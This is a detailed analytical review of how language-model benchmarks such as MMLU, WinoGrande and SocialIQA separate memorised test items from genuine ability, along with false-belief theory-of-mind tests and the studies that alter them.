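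Altering a question may also fail to prevent recall. The question-answering systems that Lewis and colleagues tested could often return a stored answer to a reworded question. A score that does not fall on altered questions therefore does not prove ability either.

The three imaginary models show what different changes can reveal:

| Change to the Alex question | Recall model | Phrase model | Ability model |
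|---|---|---|---|
| Alex becomes Sam | Probably right | Right | Right |
| The story is in completely new words | May fail | Probably right | Right |
| "None of the other answers" replaces "mop up" | Fails | Probably fails | Right |
| An insurer must photograph the mess first | Fails | Fails | Right |

Only the last two changes are likely to separate the phrase model from the ability model.

A tester can estimate how much of a fall comes from the alteration itself by altering unseen questions in the same way:

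effect of exposure = (A − B on questions the model may have seen) − (A − B on questions it cannot have seen)

This is another matched comparison, and it works only if the two sets of questions are otherwise similar.

### None of the other answers

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. They reason that a model can no longer succeed by associating the question with a familiar answer and has to reject all the remaining options.

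The study used 13,346 MMLU questions in English and in a professional Spanish translation. It also used 950 suitable questions from UNED-Access 2024, a Spanish university entrance exam that has never been public, in the original Spanish and in an English translation. The researchers asked the models to give only the letter of the answer. The table shows accuracy on the English MMLU questions and on the private exam in Spanish. The averages come from the published scores of all 16 models.

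| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Private exam, original | Private exam, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |
| Average of 16 models | 66% | 30% | 69% | 38% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues report that the models lost, on average, 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. They take the large falls as evidence that models rely on memorisation, and the larger fall on MMLU as a sign of contamination.

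If memorisation means having seen the questions, the private exam is better evidence against the first of these conclusions than for it. Average accuracy fell by 35.6 percentage points on MMLU and by 31.4 on the private exam, which the models are very unlikely to have seen. By the formula above, about four points of the MMLU drop would be due to exposure, but the exams also differ in subject and difficulty. The models might still have relied on familiar associations between questions and answers, since an unseen exam can contain those too.

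The results on translated questions do not support the contamination account. Sánchez Salido and colleagues expected accuracy to fall more in the questions' original language, because models are more likely to have seen those versions. They say they found this, but their averages show larger falls in the translated versions of both exams, though the differences are too small to matter. On MMLU, the models lost 56.9% of their accuracy in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the Spanish exam, they lost 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

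Models may also score lower because they have learned that "none of the others" is rarely right, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest. GPT-3.5 scored 9%, while random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so it must have been avoiding the new option. A model could have this general habit about exams without remembering any MMLU questions.

Training a model on "none of the above" questions can raise its score on them without teaching it much about the subjects. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, trained Llama 3 8B on questions where that option was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The model's accuracy when the option was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions rose only from 63.2% to 63.6%. Part of the gain came from choosing the option more readily, since accuracy when "none of the above" was wrong fell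 from 64.1% to 54.7%.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models compare the options and choose the one that seems least wrong. Such a model would often choose the best remaining option if the correct one were removed, even if it had never seen the question.

When the correct option in a question is replaced, one of the remaining options is sometimes a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues cite an MMLU question that asks what an unborn vertebrate is called once it has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct option is "a fetus", but if that is removed, "an embryo" is arguably the best answer. They used GPT-4o to exclude such questions, and it classified only 73% of those in science and mathematics and 50% of those in social science as suitable. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed only questions whose existing options clashed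 with the new one, and kept about 95% of MMLU. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation for the drop in scores, because Tam and colleagues still found large falls after their stricter selection, such as DeepSeek-V3's from 90.8% to 65.7%.

Students also find the format harder. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. That is a relative loss of 32%, compared with 28% for DeepSeek-V3. The exams were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a fall of this size can happen without memorised questions.

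The subject also matters. On the English version of the private exam, o3-mini scored 0.98 in mathematics both before and after the change, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In literature it fell from 0.65 to 0.05. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and check whether it is listed, but it is harder to rule out every listed interpretation of a poem. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, may have done comparatively well because they could work through a question before answering, while the prompt made the other models answer immediately.

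### The same sentences with the gap moved

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the 1,267 validation items of WinoGrande so that the gap came at the end of each sentence, while keeping the answers the same. To take an invented example, "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the _ was too big" could become "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because of the large size of the _". Five language models generated rewordings, and the researchers chose the best one for each item, corrected 433 by hand and discarded 82 faulty items.

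All the models did worse on the new sentences. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and Pythia 12B from 63% to 52%, on a test where guessing gives 50%.

Gevers and colleagues then checked whether memorisation was responsible. They found none of the validation items in Pythia's training corpus, but Pythia's scores fell anyway. They found 22 in Llama 1's corpus, mostly in academic papers, and the Llama 1 models did not do significantly better on those. They also reworded 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private, and 100 from the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older benchmark with many copies online. The averages below come from their published scores for 18 models.

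| Sentences | Original | Reworded | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, validation items | 67.8% | 58.4% | about 9 points |
| WinoGrande, test items with private answers | 67.6% | 59.0% | about 9 points |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 82.1% | 57.9% | about 24 points |

The fall is almost the same on both sets of WinoGrande items, so there is no sign that models had been recalling the validation items. Memorisation may explain some of the larger fall on the Winograd Schema Challenge. But that is a different benchmark, and earlier researchers had found that some of its sentences can be solved from word associations alone, which new wording could also disrupt.

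Gevers and colleagues conclude that memorisation had little effect, and that WinoGrande still makes models look better at reasoning than they are. The conclusion about reasoning is less secure, because they changed the scoring method along with the wording. For the original sentences, they put each option in the gap and compared the probabilities of the words after it, which are the same for both options ("was too big" in the trophy example). In the reworded sentences nothing comes after the gap, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. This puts rare options at a disadvantage, and long ones too unless the tester corrects for length. Gevers and colleagues think the new method measures understanding more directly, and suggest that it could explain the fall.

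WinoWhat also has no human scores for its reworded sentences, so it is unknown whether people would match the 94% they get on the original WinoGrande. Three annotators checked 100 of the reworded sentences and all three accepted 85, but they only judged whether the sentence was grammatical and whether the gap was at the end.

### One hundred reworded MMLU questions

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, March 2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version, which described the main people or things instead of naming them.

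| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Reddy and Karmakar interpret the lower scores as evidence that the models rely on familiar wording. But the indirect questions are harder by design, because the model first has to work out what the description refers to. The paraphrases are a fairer test, but GPT-4o wrote them and scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the original questions. The rewording may have made the questions clearer to GPT-4o, or changed some of the correct answers by mistake.

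Several of the numbers are doubtful. The table of results by subject gives the same average for the indirect questions but 66.0% for the originals, so the average fall is either 7.0 or 11.5 points. DeepSeek-R1's score of 29.2% is barely better than guessing, although Sánchez Salido and colleagues measured 72% on MMLU for a 70-billion-parameter version. When the models had to fill in a missing word from each question in another part of the study, the other five got it exactly right 50% to 62% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 never did. A fault in how Reddy and Karmakar's software read its replies seems more likely than their own explanation, which is that the model stores the ideas in the questions without the exact words.

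Reddy and Karmakar also argue that accuracy fell most in the most contaminated subjects. It fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. But each subject had only about 17 questions, so this is equivalent to all six models getting three or four more questions wrong after the change. Their own web searches also found the most contamination in science and mathematics, where accuracy fell less.

Reddy and Karmakar report that, on average across the models, 72.5% of 513 questions triggered signs of memorisation. They counted a question if the model supplied its missing word, or at least half of the wording of a missing wrong option. They compare these results with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, but a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. A fair baseline would be the model's success on new questions of the same kind.

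### Controls for altered questions

Besides altering unseen questions in the same way, testers can give the original and altered questions to people. Each person should see only one version of a question, so that the original doesn't help with the altered one. If people who know the subject also score 20 points lower on the altered questions, a model's 20-point drop is no evidence of recall. Other people, who don't know the intended answers, should check that each altered question still has exactly one right answer. This would catch cases like the fetus and the embryo.

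Several writers should produce the new versions, and none of them should be a model under test. The scoring method should stay the same. If the alteration adds an option such as "none of the others", that option should be right in some questions and wrong in others, so that a model cannot gain by always choosing or always avoiding it.

Testers should also report how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model gets 20 wrong that it previously got right, and 13 right that it previously got wrong. Its score falls by seven points, but if the changes were random, the standard error of that difference would be √(20 + 13), or about 5.7 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's improvement on its own paraphrases suggests that changes in both directions are common.

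Even a reliable fall of seven points could mean either that the model memorised a few of the questions or that it has an ability that works less well with unfamiliar wording. Human scores can't separate these explanations, because people may cope better with new wording for other reasons. The most direct way to tell them apart is to give the original and altered questions to pairs of models like those in the Hubble experiments, where only one model in each pair had seen the test items. Recall would explain the fall if only that model lost the seven points, but not if both models did.

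## SocialIQA as a test case

Niu and colleagues mention SocialIQA only to illustrate their definition. None of their six tasks involves a social situation, so their results cannot show whether models answer SocialIQA questions from memory or from an understanding of people. According to a task description that *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, doing well on SocialIQA "implies that models display some social common-sense reasoning ability". Evidence for or against this claim has to come from how the questions were written, models' scores, and searches of training text.

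### How crowd workers wrote the questions

SocialIQA has 37,588 items. Sap and colleagues started from ATOMIC, a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. It lists about 24,000 short events, such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor", along with their likely causes and effects. The inferences fall into nine types, including what PersonX needed to do beforehand and how other people will react. Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site then turned the events into questions:

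1. A worker made the event into a sentence, such as "Alex spilled food all over the floor."
2. A worker added detail to the sentence, adjusted a ready-made question ("What will Alex want to do next?"), and wrote two right answers and two wrong ones.
3. Workers saw the same situation with a different question, such as "What did Alex need to do before this?", and wrote two right answers to that. These became wrong answers to the original question.
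4. The researchers combined one right answer with the two wrong answers that followed from it least.
5. Three workers picked the best option. For the development and test items, five workers then repeated the check.

The researchers kept only items with a majority vote, and the majority's choice became the correct answer.

The third step addresses a common weakness of multiple-choice tests. People who write deliberately wrong answers tend to leave traces, such as a more negative tone, and a model can learn to spot these without reading the question. The borrowed answer "Get ready to eat" describes something sensible that Alex did before the spill, so it is wrong for a question about what comes next. Sap and colleagues measured the emotional tone of the options with a word list and found that borrowed answers were much closer to the right answers in how positive they sounded than handwritten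 wrong answers were. They also trained a program to recognise right answers by style, and used it to remove easy items from the development and test sets.

The benchmark is divided into 33,410 training items, 1,954 development items and 2,224 test items, with all the questions about one ATOMIC event in the same part. A model can legitimately be trained on the first of these parts.

### Answering without the question

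In 2019, the best model that Sap and colleagues tested was BERT-large, which they trained on the 33,410 training items. It scored 64.5% on the test set, where people scored 84.4%. The researchers also trained versions that could read only part of each item. These are the results on the development set:

| What the model could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Situation, question and options | 66.0% |
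| Question and options | 52.7% |
| Situation and options | 52.1% |
| Options only | 45.5% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| People, with the full item | 86.9% |

The model in the fourth row scored 45.5% without being given the situation, so understanding the situation cannot explain its score. Recalling the items cannot explain it either, because BERT's original training text consisted of books and Wikipedia from before the benchmark existed, and its SocialIQA practice items were about different events. The model must have had a third way to reach right answers. Despite the precautions, this produced a lead over guessing of 12.2 points, more than a third of the full model's 32.7. The full model did not necessarily answer those items in the same way, since it could have solved some of them from the situation.

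Some published items suggest how the third route works. In one, Remy is checking into a hotel, and one option is "lose her credit card". Hardly anybody wants to do that, so a model can rule the option out without the context and guess between the other two. This takes a little knowledge of people, but none of Remy's situation. In other items, a model that sees the question can rule out an option by its grammar. *Beyond Confidence* includes one that asks what Taylor will want to do next, with "Bored" among the options. Borrowed answers are especially prone to this, since they were written to fit another question.

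BERT's mistakes suggested that it relied on familiar phrases. In one item, Aubrey loses to Alex at arm wrestling, and the question is how Alex would feel. BERT chose "ashamed", which suits the loser, over "boastful". Sap and colleagues suspected that models might be learning only which words go together.

Still, BERT learned something from SocialIQA that helped it on other tests. Training on SocialIQA raised its average score from 75.0% to 80.1% on COPA, a test of likely causes and effects, and from 65.5% to 69.6% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Recall of SocialIQA items could not have produced these gains. Practice with multiple-choice questions does not seem to explain all of the COPA gain either, because training on SWAG, another benchmark of about the same size, raised the COPA average only to 76.2%.

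### From 55% to 87%

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, tested GPT-3 on the SocialIQA development items without training it on the benchmark. The largest version scored 55% with 35 solved examples in the prompt, only one point more than with 10. A different model, trained on the SocialIQA training items, had already reached 83% in 2021.

GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the main person in a situation than on questions about anyone else. In one question, Aubrey is babysitting Tracy's children for the summer to make extra money, and the model has to choose what Tracy will want to do next. The right answer is that Tracy will want to let Aubrey know she is appreciated. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is the sort of mistake the phrase model would make, because the phrase goes well with extra money even though Aubrey is the one earning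 it.

The 2022 paper concluded that making models larger was probably not the most effective way to give them social intelligence. Scores have risen a long way since then. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes results for two dozen models, all tested before the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Some of them are:

| Model | SocialIQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.6% |
| Seed 36B | 84.9% |
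| Olmo 3 32B | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.3% |
| K2-V2 70B (January 2026 version) | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0% |
| Gaperon 24B | 71.3% |

The best of these are level with the people tested in 2019, and none is among the strongest models of 2026.

Part of the rise comes from a change in scoring. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 49.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 52.2% for the 70-billion and 53.7% for the 405-billion. Taken at face value, these figures would make Meta's largest model slightly worse than GPT-3 at social questions, and the 70-billion model 31 points worse than in the *Olmo 3* table. The likeliest explanation is that the *Olmo 3* testers listed the options and had the model pick a letter, whereas Meta compared the probabilities of the answer texts, as the 2022 study of GPT-3 did. Comparing answer texts lowers scores on SocialIQA because many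 of the right answers are clumsily worded. In one of the GPT-3 examples, Kai gives Ash some bread for a sandwich, and an option for how Kai would feel is "Good they get something to eat". A model may well interpret an answer like that correctly but assign its wording a low probability.

GPT-3's 55% is therefore a poor baseline for measuring progress. It may have understood more than the score suggested.

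Newer tests of social skill leave more room for improvement. *SocialArena* (2026), which introduces one such test, still describes the social intelligence of current models as an open question. In *LUDIUS* (2026), models control a robot that deals with people in everyday situations. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall. Across six models, theory of mind (working out what others believe, want, intend or feel) came 14th out of 15 skills, with a pass rate of 66.1%. Pass rates for handling ambiguous instructions and repairing misunderstandings were close to 88%.

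These percentages are not comparable with SocialIQA scores, because a robot cannot pass by choosing one of three options at random. Some failures also had little to do with social understanding. Several weaker models wrote a reply but never issued the command to speak, so the person heard nothing.

### Items with a disputed answer

The SocialIQA answer key contains some doubtful answers, which limits how high a model can score without having memorised the key. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had people rate the plausibility of each option in 125 development-set items on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rater saw only one option per question, and each option got five ratings. In 28 of the 125 items (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the one in the key.

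One of the 28 is about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer. None of the three seems clearly wrong.

The 22.4% figure probably overstates how much of the key is wrong. The raters often disagreed, and with five ratings per option, chance can decide which of two close options scores highest. When Palta and colleagues showed other people the whole question with all three options, the majority agreed with the key more than 87% of the time, so the key probably conflicts with majority opinion on fewer than 13% of items. The researchers read the 28 items and found two common problems: questions that depended on an unstated assumption, and options that didn't fit the question.

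They then tested nine language models on the same items. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 26 disputed and 89 undisputed questions, presumably because the other ten were used as examples in the prompts.

| | Disputed items | Undisputed items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% |
| Yi 34B | 61.5% | 94.4% |
| Yi 9B | 73.1% | 91.0% |
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% |
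| People | 71.2% | 94.4% |

On the undisputed items, Yi 34B did exactly as well as people. On the disputed ones, the models mostly did worse. A model that had memorised the key would choose the official answer even when another was more plausible, so it should do better than people where the key is odd. GPT-4 got 14 of the 26 disputed items right, and the average model did no better. These scores show no sign that the models had memorised the key, but with so few items, each has a standard error of about 10 points, so they can't exclude some recall.

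By the same reasoning, a model that always gave the answer most people prefer would score around 87% to 89%, and the best models in the *Olmo 3* table are almost there. A score well above that range, such as 97%, would suggest that the model had learned the peculiarities of this answer key, from copies of the items or from the training set.

### What searches of training text found

SocialIQA answers average only 3.6 tokens, too short for exact recall to be strong evidence of memorisation. Recalling all three options, about 11 tokens in total, would be stronger evidence, especially where the wording is strange. In one item, Kai buys something on Amazon, and a wrong option for what Kai will want to do next is "wanted to save money on shipping", whose tense doesn't fit the question. A model that produced this option without being shown it would probably have memorised it.

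For Llama 3, Meta searched the corpus instead. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that 63% of SocialIQA items were contaminated by the 8-gram overlap rule, with estimated performance gains of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 points for the three model sizes. Dividing each gain by 0.63 gives the gap between flagged and clean items. If Meta used the same scores as in its main results, the accuracies were roughly these:

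| Llama 3 model | All items | Clean items | Flagged items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 49.5% | 47.5% | 50.7% | 3.2 points |
| 70B | 52.2% | 49.9% | 53.6% | 3.7 points |
| 405B | 53.7% | 51.1% | 55.2% | 4.1 points |

A four-point gap is small for a benchmark with so many flagged items. Even if recall caused the whole gap, removing its effect would lower the largest model's score from 53.7% to 51.1%, still well above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

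The gap is also uncertain. Meta gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.2 points for the model's score, which fits the 1,954 development items. About 1,231 of those would be flagged and 723 clean, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.552 × 0.448 / 1231 + 0.511 × 0.489 / 723) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The estimate of 4.1 is less than two standard errors from zero, and as with Meta's other results, the choice of threshold probably inflates it. The three models don't provide three independent confirmations either, since they answered the same questions and Meta set one threshold for all of them.

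Singh and colleagues, whose method Meta adapted, had found no effect on SocialIQA. Their rules flagged up to about half of the items for the Llama 1 and Pythia models, but none of their four overlap scores showed a significant gain for any of the seven models.

Even a real gap could reflect easier questions instead of memory. *Gaperon* (2025) flagged the MMLU questions that appear in OLMo 2's training data and then tested several models on them. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different training corpus, scored 10.9 points higher on the flagged science and mathematics questions than on the others, and 14.2 points higher on the flagged humanities questions. This doesn't prove that the flagged questions were easier, because Llama may have been trained on many of the same web pages. But it shows that a large gap can appear even when the flags come from another model's corpus, so the four-point gap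 on SocialIQA needs no special explanation.

### A question eight tokens long

Other searches have found almost no copies of SocialIQA. *FLUX* (2026) screened about 62 million documents, or some 60 billion tokens, for exact and nearly exact matches with nine benchmarks, and found one document that matched SocialIQA, compared with 117 for MMLU. The 13-word search in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* also found almost none. Llama 3's corpus is about 250 times the size of the one screened for *FLUX*, so it should contain more matches, but size alone cannot explain the difference between one document and 63% of the items, so the matching rule must matter too.

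SocialIQA's questions are largely stock phrases, which probably inflates Meta's figure. "What will Alex want to do next?" has seven words and a question mark, or about eight tokens, so it is a complete 8-gram by itself. The whole Alex item, including the situation, question and right answer, has about 28 tokens, so a match on the question alone would cover 29% of it. If Meta's threshold for this benchmark was lower than that, the item would count as contaminated even if the corpus contained nothing about spilled food.

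The matching text could easily be another SocialIQA item. About 29% of the questions ask what somebody will want to do, and the writers often reused first names. The questions in the training set use only 1,165 distinct tokens in total, compared with 15,764 for the situations. A single web page with a different question about a different Alex would be enough to produce a match. This is an inference from the wording of the questions, not a finding by Meta, though stock phrases cause the same problem on WorldSense.

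Stock questions can't account for the whole 63%. "How would Robin feel afterwards?" has only six tokens, and so do the usual questions about people's motives and character. These three types make up 48% of the items, and in those items any run of eight tokens must include part of the situation or the answer. Some of the remaining matches will be ordinary English, and some may be real copies. A tester could separate these cases by leaving the question out of the search and reporting how many items match on both the situation and the right answer.

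If the matches do come from other SocialIQA items, the corpus contains part of the benchmark's training set. Training on that set took a model to 83% in 2021, about where most of the 2025 models are. It would help with every question of this kind, including those that no search flags, so the clean items would no longer show how the model would have done without it. The estimated gain could then be close to zero even if this training had raised the score by many points. For SocialIQA, this seems a more serious possibility than recall of individual test items, and none of the searches described here can measure it.

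### Agreeing with the majority

A model that scored 85% without such practice would have agreed with a handful of crowd workers 85% of the time. The SocialIQA answer key records what most of those workers expected of a person in Alex's position. Alex is fictional, so she has no actual wishes that could prove the majority wrong, whereas in arithmetic a majority can be wrong about the answer.

Predicting what most people would expect is a useful skill for an assistant, but it differs from working out what a particular person wants. Somebody who says that Ash would feel proud has understood the situation but gets no mark. Palta and colleagues point out that their raters were all in the United States and that social common sense varies between cultures. A reader from elsewhere might lose marks for answering according to different customs.

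Majority voting may also favour the phrase model. The researchers discarded questions on which the workers could not agree, which leaves more conventional situations that people are likely to describe in similar words. However, Sap and colleagues point out that writers tend to leave out what everybody knows. Few people record that they wiped the floor after dropping a plate of food, so the most obvious answers may be less common in text than in life.

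Niu and colleagues' definition is also awkward here because it treats success that comes from similar text as memorisation, even though people get some of their social knowledge from text too. Someone who has never been to a funeral may know from novels what to say to the widow, and we wouldn't normally call that a failure to understand funerals. Psychologists also disagree about how far language is responsible for theory of mind in children, as Sap and colleagues noted in 2022. Some think that learning a language makes it possible, while others think that infants have some of the ability before they can speak. The comparison with people is limited, because children also watch faces and take part in quarrels, which a language model in pretraining does not. Still, it shows that learning about people from words doesn't by itself mean that a model lacks genuine social understanding.

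A better criterion is whether the model can still apply the knowledge correctly when the details change. In SocialIQA's arm-wrestling situation, a tester could ask how Alex would feel and then how Aubrey would feel, with the same three options both times, and give a mark only if both answers are right. Random guessing would succeed one time in nine. A model that only connects losing with "ashamed" would get Aubrey right and Alex wrong every time, so it would score 50% on the separate questions and zero on the pairs. BERT and GPT-3 both made mistakes of this kind, so the test would have caught a weakness in real models.

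The tester could then change the situation so that the usual answer no longer holds. For example, Alex might find out that Aubrey had a sprained wrist and said nothing about it. Many people would then expect Alex to feel uncomfortable about winning, though others might still say boastful. Each new version would need its own vote, from more people than the original three to eight, and the tester should publish how the votes split. If 19 out of 20 people change their answer when they hear about the wrist and the model doesn't, the model has missed something that people understand. With an even split, the tester couldn't use the model's answer to judge its understanding.

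## False-belief stories

A bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She can't see inside it, but she reads the label. What does she believe is in the bag? The answer is chocolate, although the reader knows it is popcorn.

This is a false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something untrue and the reader must predict what the character will think or do. Psychologists use these tasks to study theory of mind in children, who usually begin to pass them at about four. In another classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child must say where Sally will look for it.

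These stories are better than SocialIQA for distinguishing memory from ability. The right answer follows from the story, so it doesn't have to be settled by vote. Psychologists have been publishing and discussing the stories since the 1980s, so a large training corpus probably contains many of them, with the answers. A small change can also reverse the right answer. If the bag is transparent, Sam can see the popcorn, and a model that has only learned that people in such stories believe the label will answer wrongly.

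### Kosinski's forty stories

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. The 2024 journal version added a newer model, GPT-4, which solved 75% of the tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, put this at about the level of six-year-olds. They explain that Kosinski guarded against memorisation by having a research assistant, who did not know the hypothesis, write 40 new stories.

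Kosinski had the models complete sentences. Given the popcorn story followed by "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When a further sentence had Sam open the bag and look inside, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. The story mentions each food twice, so a model could not find either answer by counting which food was mentioned more often.

New stories rule out exact recall, but they can still share a plot with old ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reuses Kosinski's stories, mentions the shortcut of presuming that the main character will make a mistake. A model that does this can pass every false-belief story without considering what the character has seen. Kosinski included control stories to exclude simple rules. In a letter to the journal, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang,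 Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for more control stories to test for explanations such as learned associations.

### Ullman's eight alterations

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer, which is "chocolate" in the first four rows and the place where the cat was before Mark moved it in the others. The last column covers sentences about what Sam loves eating or where John or Mark will look.

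| Change to the story | What the character believes | What the character likes or does |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
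| Mark has phoned John to tell him about the move | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. Ullman first reported an error in the remaining case too, but later traced it to a stray double space in the prompt, which alone raised "chocolate" from 36% to 53%.

The row about reading is less clear than the others. If Sam cannot read the label or see into the bag, she has no idea what it contains, so neither food is a correct ending for the sentence. A probability of 98% for chocolate is still a bad sign. The row about Mark is the most damaging, because he put the cat in the box himself and the correct answer requires no reasoning about transparency or trust.

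### What the failures prove

Ullman's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system with theory of mind would respond correctly when a story changes what a character can see or has heard.
2. GPT-3.5 did not.
3. Failures like these should outweigh a high average score.
4. Researchers should start by presuming that a model lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none.
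5. GPT-3.5 therefore probably lacks theory of mind.

Ullman defends the third premise with an analogy. If a machine gets 100 products such as 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should call it 99% successful at multiplication. The failure suggests that it memorised answers and has no general method.

This is a good reason not to conclude that the machine can multiply in general, but it doesn't show that every right answer came from memory. A child who multiplies small numbers by repeated addition will also fail on 213 × 261, even though she worked out 5 × 5 rather than recalling it. GPT-3.5's failures likewise don't show how it solved the original stories. Kosinski also points out, in a rejoinder reproduced in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks.

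An altered story may also require an extra step that has little to do with beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step where the model went wrong. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. The researchers changed a few words at a time and collected 20 answers per story from GPT-4. Guessing would score 50%.

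| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent, and Anna reads the label | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
| She then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

The last version was worded no more like Kosinski's stories than the first, so similarity to familiar examples is unlikely to explain the rise. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns. However, telling the model that Anna recognises the ice cream nearly tells it what she believes. Pi and colleagues accept that inferring "she recognises" from "she looks" is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. They found where GPT-4 goes wrong, but the error may still be a failure of social understanding.

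Some alterations are not trivial for people either. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared language models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs. According to Pi and colleagues, the people in that study also did relatively badly when the container was transparent.

Ullman expected later models to pass such tests, and also addressed what a pass would show. Kosinski had argued that if models pass the tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman appeals to the process account of ability, citing Block, and replies that a test can be valid for children and still prove little about a machine. If a tester already has good reason to think that a model solves the stories in some unsuitable way, a pass should not persuade them that it has theory of mind. This argument depends on finding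 out how the model solves the stories.

### Reasoning models and new alterations

By 2026, Ullman's altered stories had been online for three years and could themselves be in training data. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote new stories based on the same eight changes for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026). In one of them, Jake finds a see-through shoebox labelled "nike shoes" with toys inside.

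They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without its written reasoning. A correct answer with a correct explanation got full marks. A near miss got half marks, as did a mistake that the model corrected when asked why. The percentages below are averages of the published scores, which leave out the eighth change, the question about the person who moved the object.

| Model | Five alterations (10 questions) | Objects in transparent containers or on top of things (4 questions) |
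|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe a box held shoes, although Jake had just put toys in it and written the label himself. Claude corrected this when asked why. De Haan and colleagues infer that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and does not give them a new kind of social ability. That is plausible, but it rests on very few questions, and the two versions of Claude differed by only three marks out of ten.

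The models failed almost all of the stories in the last column. In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The models said that Adu would look for the flower on the chest when he came back. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they would have to picture the room to solve the problem. Claude's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that it took the story for a standard one. It called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer.

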